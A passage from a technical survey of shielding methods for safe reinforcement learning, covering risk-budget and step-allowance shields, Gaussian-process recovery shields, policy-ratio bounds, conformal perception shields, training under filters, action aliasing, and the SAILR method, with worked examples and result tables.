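This omission can push the probability of failure above ν. Suppose ν is 10%, with an allowance of 5% for each of two steps. At the first step, the shield blocks the agent's proposal, and the backup action fails with probability 9%. At the second, the shield permits an action that fails with probability 4.9%. The total probability of failure is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049 ≈ 13.5%. The theorem holds if the designer first subtracts q(s_0) from ν and divides only the remainder among the steps.

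Equal allowances are often very strict, so Goodall and Belardinelli use a running budget in practice. After each step, they subtract only the immediate risk of failure and adjust the remainder for the fact that the agent has survived. Under this rule, the total risk can exceed the limit even when the backup policy is perfectly safe in the starting state. Suppose the budget is 10%, and the agent's first action leads with equal probability to a state where the backup policy fails with probability 19% or to one where it is safe. The action's risk is 9.5%, so the shield permits it. The first step carried no immediate risk, so the agent still has the full 10% in the safe state and can take an action there with a risk of 9.9%. The total risk is half of 19% plus half of 9.9%, or about 14.5%. As with the optimistic shield, the agent has used the same budget on two alternative paths.

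They compared this method with the 2025 risk-budget shield and gave both methods the true model. The table shows the measured probability of staying safe and the average return.

| Task | Required safety | *RECREG*: safety | Return | Risk budget: safety | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
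| Grid world with bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

The two values below the required level are within the stated margins of error. The risk-budget shield permits more policies in theory, but Goodall and Belardinelli found that its larger set of choices made learning harder.

When the model is unknown, the shield can estimate it and subtract a safety margin ε′ from each allowance. This is valid if every estimated transition distribution is within ε′/H* of the true one, measured by half the L1 distance, where H* is a number of steps within which any excessive risk must appear. The theorem multiplies (H*/ε′)² by the number of states to get the required visits to each state-action pair. If ν is 5% over 100 steps, each allowance is 0.0005. With half of this as the margin and H* = 10, (H*/ε′)² is 1.6 billion, before multiplying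 by the number of states.

The theorem's confidence also falls with each step because the shield may estimate risks by simulating random runs, and each new check can be wrong. If the model is fixed and the shield calculates the risks exactly, a single confidence statement is enough for all steps, as in robust shielding.

A version for large problems uses neural networks to predict what will happen next. In tests on the Atari game Seaquest, the allowance was 0.01 per step and an episode could last up to 27,000 steps. Over an episode of that length, the allowances sum to far more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

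### Unknown continuous dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines step allowances with a learned model of motion for robots with continuous states. A Gaussian process predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction, which is larger where data is scarce. The designer must supply a simple backup controller and its invariant set.

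Before each action, the shield predicts the next state and then the states that would follow if the backup controller took over. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield permits the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

The robot starts inside the invariant set, so q(s_0) = 0 and the problem in the proof of *RECREG* does not arise. If each permitted action leads to a failed recovery with probability at most ε_t, the total risk is at most the sum of the ε_t. For this bound to hold, the uncertainty estimates must be correct and the predicted distributions must be close to normal.

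The ellipsoids are too small to guarantee a risk of at most ε_t per action. Their radius is the number of standard deviations that a single normal variable exceeds with probability ε_t, which is enough for one flat boundary at one time step. A ten-step recovery inside a box with eight faces involves 80 such tests, so the risk per action can be up to 80ε_t. Keeping the total risk within ε_t = 0.00001 requires increasing the radius only from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations.

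Calculating the ellipsoids directly avoids a large number of simulations. To verify a risk of 0.00001 with 99% confidence by random sampling, the shield would need about 460,000 simulated runs without failure before every action. (The paper gives 46,000, but its own formula yields the higher number.)

In ten tasks, each repeated five times, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training. Some violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated. In one obstacle task, the shielded agent's average return was 22.9. A standard algorithm with a penalty for violations averaged 34.2 but was unsafe in every measured episode.

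The hardest task was a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables. The allowance was 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps, which guaranteed a safety probability of at least 0.90. The robot never fell, but the shield intervened on every step, so its return of 1,000 came entirely from the backup controller. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the controller's limited ability and the small verified invariant set.

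### Distance from a policy known to be safe

A guarantee is possible without any model or critic if the new policy stays close to one that engineers have already tested. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, first run a base policy N times. If no run violates the safety rule, the base policy's failure probability per run is at most ε, with confidence 1 − (1−ε)^N. As in the earlier test of a backup policy, 3,000 safe runs give an ε of about 0.001.

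They then limit how much more likely the new policy can make any action. If its probability (or density) for every action in every state is at most α times that of the base policy, its failure probability over a run of T steps is at most

ε α^T.

The probability of a path is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. Dividing the path's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy cancels the transition probabilities, because both policies face the same environment. This leaves a product of T ratios of action probabilities, each at most α. Summing over all paths that end in failure gives the bound.

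Cloete and colleagues enforce the limit by replacing the new policy's action distribution in each state with the closest one that meets the limit. This works like a shield that acts on distributions instead of single actions.

The table shows the bound for ε = 0.001, assuming that the base policy has been tested on runs of the length shown.

| Largest ratio α | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Bound reaches 1 after |
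|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0016 | 0.0027 | 695 steps |
| 1.1 | 0.0026 | 0.117 | above 1 | 73 steps |
| 2 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 | 10 steps |

To keep the failure probability from rising more than tenfold over 100 steps, α must be at most 1.023. For a single continuous action with a normal distribution, the mean can then move by only about 0.023 standard deviations.

The failure probability can grow as fast as the exponential bound. If failure requires the same unlikely action on all T steps, multiplying that action's probability by α multiplies the failure probability by α^T. Most accidents need fewer mistakes, and then the bound can be extremely loose. In the running example, suppose the base policy is the imperfectly shielded one, which goes fast 5% of the time and fails within 100 steps with probability 0.049. With α = 1.1, a new policy can go fast at most 5.5% of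 the time, so its true failure probability is at most 0.054, while the bound is 672.

Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes trivial for long episodes and recommend it for tasks with few steps. In their experiments, the agent had to reach a goal within a time limit while avoiding hazards, and stronger guarantees led to lower performance, as expected.

### Errors in perception

A shield with a perfect model can still fail if it misidentifies the current state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that estimates its state from complex observations such as images. The shield uses conformal prediction, which replaces the single estimate with a set of candidate states, using a calibration sample with known states so that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action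 only if it would be safe in every candidate state.

This guarantee covers only one step. To extend it to a whole run, one can track an occupancy vector, which lists the undiscounted probability of being in each state after t steps without a failure. Suppose that, in every state and whatever happened before, the set contains the true state with probability at least 99%, and that the shield is reliable whenever it does. Each step then preserves at least 99% of the vector's total, so the probability of remaining safe is at least 0.904 after 10 steps, 0.366 after 100 and 0.00004 after 1,000.

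The true probability of safety may be much higher, because missing the true state does not always lead to a dangerous action. If one miss in a hundred causes a failure, the safety probability after 100 steps is at least 0.990. But estimating that fraction requires data from the particular agent, and a different policy may propose more dangerous actions when perception fails.

Larger candidate sets reduce misses but leave fewer permitted actions. If the candidates for an aircraft taxiing along a runway include positions near both edges, there may be no steering command that is safe for all of them. The standard conformal guarantee also holds only on average over situations like those in the calibration sample, but an agent may spend most of its time in the situations where its perception is worst.

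### Which bounds stay informative over long runs

The table compares the guarantees for small example errors. For *ProSh*, the run length is the effective horizon H, and each value is the amount added to the budget when failure ends the run.

| Guarantee | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProSh*, critic error 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Robust shielding, limit 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
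| Equal step allowances of 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Shrinking step allowances that sum to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *SPoRt*, ε = 0.001 and α = 1.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0027 | above 1 |
| Perception that misses the state with probability 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.63 |

Only robust shielding and shrinking allowances keep the same bound at every run length. Robust shielding does this by collecting enough data in advance. If the intervals are too wide for the intended run, no shield that meets the limit can be built, so the designer discovers the problem before deployment.

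Shrinking allowances restrict the agent more as the run continues. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest making ε_t proportional to 1/(t+1)², which has a finite sum. If the allowances sum to 0.01, they are 0.006 on the first step, 0.0000006 on the hundredth and 0.00000000006 on the ten-thousandth. The critic must be accurate to the same degree, and if even the backup policy is riskier than the allowance, the shield blocks every proposal.

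The relative-risk rule of Wagener and colleagues, with threshold ε_t, would avoid that last problem, and the same proof would still give the bound q(s_0) + Σ_t ε_t.

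## Training under a shield and the best safe policy

The value loss L compares a shielded policy with the same policy unshielded. An agent that trains with the shield on can learn which permitted actions yield the highest return, so it is more natural to compare it with the best safe policy, which has the highest return of all policies that never fail.

### The filtered process

Oh and colleagues treat the perfect shield described earlier, which they call a perfect filter, as part of the environment. Let φ(s,a) be the action the shield executes when the agent proposes a in state s. φ(s,a) equals a if a is safe, and is a safe replacement otherwise.

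The filtered process is a Markov decision process whose states are those of Ω, the largest set from which the agent can stay safe forever. The agent may propose any action, and the outcome is that of the filtered action:

P_φ(s′|s,a) = P(s′|s,φ(s,a)) and r_φ(s,a) = r(s,φ(s,a)).

The learning algorithm records the proposal, the reward and the next state, and needs no information about the filter. A policy is ε-optimal if its return from every state is within ε of the highest possible. The main theorem is that if a policy is ε-optimal in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter in the original environment gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

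A proposal policy π earns the same return in the filtered process as the executed policy π′ earns in the original one, because both lead to the same actions, rewards and states. Every executed policy is safe, because the filter executes only safe actions. The agent can also follow any safe policy by proposing its actions, which the filter does not change. The highest return in the filtered process therefore equals the highest return of any safe policy, and if π is within ε of that return, so is π′. Oh and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that the equations for the two optimal value functions are identical.

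A fully trained agent can propose the best safe action itself, so this argument does not depend on the shield's replacement actions. For a fixed policy, those actions can determine most of the lost return.

The theorem also covers convergence. With a fixed filter, the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with bounded rewards, so an algorithm that provably converges on such processes also converges here, provided its usual conditions hold, such as trying every action often enough. The theorem does not cover a shield that changes during training, for example by updating its critic.

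Suppose the running example had a third action, a medium speed that earns 0.7 per step and never causes failure. The unshielded policy still picks fast or slow with equal probability, and the filter replaces fast with slow. Without further training, the shielded agent earns 6. After training in the filtered process, it chooses medium speed and earns 7, the return of the best safe policy.

### Does the filter cost performance?

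Oh and colleagues cite four earlier papers for the view that hard safety constraints interfere with learning and limit final performance, and they call this view a misconception. For a perfect filter, the theorem supports them, as long as the comparison is with the best safe policy. In the example, an agent that always goes fast earns 9.17, which an agent trained under the filter cannot match. The best safe policy earns 2.17 less, and any other method that never fails loses at least as much.

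A filter that is stricter than necessary can lower the return of even a fully trained agent. If the filter in the example also blocked medium speed, the agent would earn 6 however long it trained. The bound L ≤ HF for fixed policies limits this loss. Let F* be the first-activation weight when the best safe policy runs under the stricter filter. Filtering lowers that policy's return by at most HF*, and the best policy in the stricter filtered process does at least as well as the filtered version. A fully trained agent therefore ends up at most HF* below the best safe policy. If the filter activates in 1% of the best safe policy's runs, the agent loses at most 1% of the maximum return.

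The theorem also requires a failure probability of exactly zero. Suppose the designer in the original two-action example accepts a violation value of 0.02. A policy that goes fast on 20.4% of working steps meets this limit and earns 6.69, while an agent under the perfect filter can earn at most 6. A positive limit requires a different kind of shield, such as the risk-budget shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

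### Tests on simulated driving

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with the simulated car and the simulation-based and neural-network filters described earlier. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

In the Goal task, agents trained under either filter reached almost the same return as an unfiltered agent using the same learning algorithm. In the Circle task, the simulation-based filter led to a significantly higher return than the unfiltered agent's, and the network-based filter roughly matched it. The constrained-learning method of Achiam and colleagues reached a much lower return than the filtered agents after 100,000 training steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. With longer training, it caught up in Goal, but its return in Circle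 stayed below that of the agents trained under the simulation-based filter.

These results show that filtering need not reduce performance, but they are a weak test of the theorem. The unfiltered agent's episodes ended at the first collision, so it too had a strong incentive to drive safely. Neither filter was exactly the perfect one, and the experiment did not compute the return of the best safe policy. Both filters also relied on a fallback policy that had trained for two million steps, at least 13 times as many as were allotted to training on the task. The reported violations cover only the task training.

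### How fast the agent learns

The theorem applies in the limit of infinite training and gives no rate of convergence, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work. In the Circle task, the agent learned considerably faster with the simulation-based filter. This is probably because driving faster earns more reward but brings the car closer to the wall, so an unfiltered agent loses much of its training time to crashes. The gain was smaller in the Goal task, where the shortest path was often safe anyway.

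*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern with agents that observe only part of the state. The shield tracks every state the environment could be in and permits an action only if the agent can still guarantee safety afterwards. It needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

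In one of the six grid tasks, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. Random behaviour therefore earned the reward often enough for the agent to learn from that reward. In another task, the shield raised the random agent's chance of reaching the goal only from 1% to 8%, and learning barely improved. The collisions this shield prevented were already unlikely, and a shield does not direct the agent towards the goal.

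### Action aliasing

A shield can also slow learning by hiding differences between the agent's proposed actions. Suppose a car's safe steering commands lie between −1 and 1, and a projection filter executes the safe command closest to each proposal. Proposals of 1.1, 3 and 50 all become 1, so they have the same consequences. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

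Aliasing can stall learning in many algorithms for continuous actions. These algorithms train a network to estimate the return of each action, then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. If the policy proposes 3 and the best command is 0.5, the proposal should decrease. But every proposal above 1 has the same return, so an accurate estimate is flat there, and the policy stays at 3 while the car keeps steering at 1.

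Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of including the filter in training:

- As part of the environment, as in the filtered process. The network estimates the return of the proposal, and the learning algorithm needs no changes.
- As part of the policy. The network estimates the return of the executed action, and the algorithm calculates how this action would change if the proposal changed.

In the second version, the estimate can have the correct slope at the executed command of 1. The algorithm then multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed command changes with the proposal, which is zero for every proposal above 1. With several control variables, only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set disappears, so the policy can still move along the boundary. At a corner, it may get stuck altogether.

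Markgraf and colleagues prove that the policy and environment versions have the same highest achievable return when the safe set is convex. They also prove that the two make identical updates for a class of algorithms with a random policy and a network that estimates only state values. With deterministic policies, the two versions learn differently. Aliasing affects every update in the policy version that involves a blocked proposal. In the environment version, aliasing stops learning only if the value estimate is accurate, because errors in the estimate can leave enough of a slope to help the policy escape.

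The usual remedy in the environment version subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. This restores a gradient toward the safe set. In the policy version, one remedy adds the same squared distance directly to the training objective, but this moves proposed actions only to the boundary of the safe set and doesn't account for later interventions. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second network that estimates all future penalties, which can also move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

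The table gives their average test returns for TD3, a standard algorithm with a deterministic policy. Higher returns (closer to zero) are better. The remedy columns show returns for the best of four penalty weights and, for the policy version, the better of the two remedies.

| Task | Environment | Environment, with penalty | Policy | Policy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
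| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Managing a building's energy use | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy version did much worse than the environment version in three of the four tasks, as the analysis predicts. With a remedy, it matched or beat the environment version, but it had eight chances to find a good setting, compared with four for the environment version. It also took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long to compute.

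Penalties that reduced interventions had mixed effects on the return. For the quadrotor, the strongest penalty reduced interventions from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. In the energy task, a penalty that eliminated interventions lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

That drop must come from the learning process or the limits of the policy network, because the penalty does not conflict with the task. The agent can itself propose any safe actions the filter would produce and incur no penalty, so the highest achievable return stays the same. The optimality theorem guarantees that a good policy exists, but a practical algorithm may still fail to find it.

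### Training for operation without the shield

The optimality theorem applies only if the shield stays on after training. In the running example with two actions, the shield replaces every fast proposal with the slow action, so proposing fast and proposing slow have the same result. Every policy is therefore optimal under the shield, including the one that always proposes fast. Without the shield, that policy would take the dangerous fast action on every step.

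A designer may still want to remove the shield after training, perhaps because it requires a simulator or more computing power than the deployed system has. SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, trains a policy to act without the shield. When the shield blocks a proposed action during training, the backup policy takes over in the real environment, but the learning algorithm receives data from a surrogate process in which the blocked action incurs a penalty of R and ends the episode.

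Let Ṽ^π be the return of π in the surrogate process. Lemma 1 of Wagener and colleagues compares it with the ordinary unshielded return:

R F(π) ≤ V^π − Ṽ^π ≤ (R + H) F(π),

where F(π) is the first-activation weight. The two processes are identical until the first blocked proposal, at step τ. From then on, π would earn between 0 and H in the original process, but it receives −R in the surrogate. The difference is between R and R + H, discounted by γ^τ, and averaging over runs gives the lemma.

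In the running example, with the fast action blocked and R = 1, the policy that goes fast half the time has a surrogate return of −0.36 and an ordinary return of 7.66. The difference is 8.02, which is within the lemma's bounds of 0.91 and 10.

### Why the agent needs an alternative

The agent can learn to avoid interventions only if it always has an action that is not blocked. Wagener and colleagues call a blocked set partial if every state with a blocked action also has an unblocked one. The relative-risk rule always produces a partial set when its threshold η is zero or more. The action with the lowest estimated risk cannot be riskier than the backup policy's average choice, so the rule never blocks it. A limit on absolute risk can block every action in a state, as it would block both braking and steering in the earlier example of a car sliding on ice.

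If the blocked set is partial and the penalty is above zero, an optimal policy in the surrogate process never triggers the shield (Proposition 6). Any policy that sometimes proposes blocked actions would earn a higher return if these were replaced with permitted ones, because the agent would avoid the penalty and could go on to earn rewards, which are never negative.

Without the partial condition, the agent may accept the penalty to collect earlier rewards. In an example from Wagener and colleagues, one route earns 1 immediately but leads to a state whose only action is blocked, while the other route earns nothing. If the penalty is R, the first route is worth 1 − γR, so the agent prefers it whenever R is below 1/γ. If the blocked state comes T steps after the reward, the penalty must exceed 1/γ^T, which is about 152 when γ = 0.99 and T = 500. No single penalty is large enough for every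 environment, and very large penalties make learning unstable.

If the backup policy can do things the agent cannot, such as operating an external kill switch, the existence of a safe backup action does not show that the agent has a permitted action. Wagener and colleagues separately assume that the agent has one.

### The guarantee for the unshielded policy

Theorem 1 of Wagener and colleagues concerns a policy π̂ that is within ε of optimal in the surrogate process with R = 1. If π* is any policy chosen for comparison, then without the shield

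V^π* − V^π̂ ≤ 2H F(π*) + ε, and

C^π̂ ≤ q(d_0,μ) + H min(σ + η, 2) + ε.

The bound on lost return follows from Lemma 1. Moving to the surrogate process lowers the return of π* by at most (1 + H)F(π*), which is no more than 2H F(π*). In the surrogate process, π̂ is at most ε worse than π*, and the return of π̂ is at least as high in the original process.

The safety bound starts from the bound on violations for shielded policies and adds the effect of removing the shield. Without the shield, a run of π̂ can fail before or after the first action that the shield would block. Failures before any such action are at least as likely with the shield on, and later failures add at most F(π̂) to the violation value. Therefore C^π̂ ≤ C^π̂′ + F(π̂), where π̂′ is the shielded version of π̂. F(π̂) is at most ε/R, because replacing the blocked actions would avoid a penalty of R F(π̂), and π̂ is within ε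 of the optimum.

The usefulness of the first bound depends on the comparison policy. In the running example, the always-slow policy never triggers the shield, so π̂ earns at least 6 − ε. The always-fast policy triggers it immediately, and the bound allows a loss of 20, although the true loss is 3.17. If π* never fails and the shield uses the exact values of the least-risk policy with a threshold of zero, then F(π*) = 0. The trained policy is then within ε of the best safe policy, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem, but it no longer needs the shield.

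The ε in the safety bound is a practical weakness because it measures return. With H = 100, a policy whose return falls short of the optimum by 1% of the maximum return has ε = 1, and the bound on its violation value exceeds 1. A larger penalty R reduces the effect of ε, since the general terms are (R + H)F(π*) for lost return and ε/R for safety. Setting R = H makes the first term 2H F(π*) and reduces the second from 1 to 0.01. This works only if the algorithm still gets within ε of the optimum, which a large penalty can make harder.

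If the filter is perfect, the episode doesn't have to end when the filter blocks a proposal. Suppose the episode continues and the agent receives a penalty of R for each blocked proposal. The best safe policy receives no penalty, so an ε-optimal policy's expected discounted penalty is at most ε, and its expected discounted number of activations is at most ε/R. F can't exceed that number, so the policy's violation value without the filter is also at most ε/R, as in SAILR. The distance-based penalties tested by Markgraf and colleagues don't give this bound, because an agent can make many slightly unsafe proposals with almost no penalty.

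### Experiments with SAILR

In Wagener and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated point robot earned reward for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so the best unrestricted route was unsafe. The backup policy braked to a stop. The safety critic was either a neural network or a simulation, and one of the simulations assumed half the robot's true mass. All three versions of SAILR had fewer training violations than three constrained-learning methods, and their final policies, run without the shield, were safer and earned more than those the other methods produced.

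These results depended on a cautious critic that also counted coming close to the boundary as a cost. When the critic counted only violations, only the version with the correct simulation still combined safe training with high returns. With the wrong mass, violations accumulated during training, and the policy's return and safety declined.

The second experiment required one link of a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, to stay at a height between 0.4 and 1. One shield used the height heuristic mentioned earlier and blocked an action if the predicted height after the next step was outside 0.4 to 0.9. The other shield planned 16 steps ahead.

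With the heuristic, the robot had no violations in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe without the shield. Wagener and colleagues suggest that the blocked set was not partial, because by the time the heuristic detected a problem, the robot may have had no action that would keep the link in range. During training, the episode ended at that point and the robot was reset, so the agent's only losses were a small penalty of 0.1 and any future reward. In deployment, the same behaviour led to a violation.

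Looking further ahead lets a shield intervene while the agent still has a permitted alternative. The policies trained with the planning shield were consistently safe in deployment and had returns comparable to those of Achiam and colleagues' method. For both shields, larger penalties made the deployed policies safer but lowered their returns. The absence of violations during shielded training is therefore poor evidence that a policy is safe without the shield.

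### Switching the shield off gradually

Carr and colleagues tested removing the shield during training, without a special penalty for interventions. Their agents trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes. The shield then either stopped at once or acted with a probability that declined gradually to zero. The table shows the number of violations in 5,000 training episodes, averaged over the six tasks. Each episode could have at most one violation.

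| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After a sudden switch, the agent had to discover which actions the shield had been blocking. With a gradual switch, it occasionally experienced the consequences of unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them, and it could adjust its policy in time. The low number of violations during training partly reflects the shield's continued protection, but violations after training were also lower by a factor of 100 than with the sudden switch.

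This method has no bound like SAILR's, and the agent must experience some real failures to learn. Carr and colleagues recommend it mainly for cases where the shield is overly cautious and entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical to safety. SAILR instead uses simulated penalties, so the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous action without taking it.
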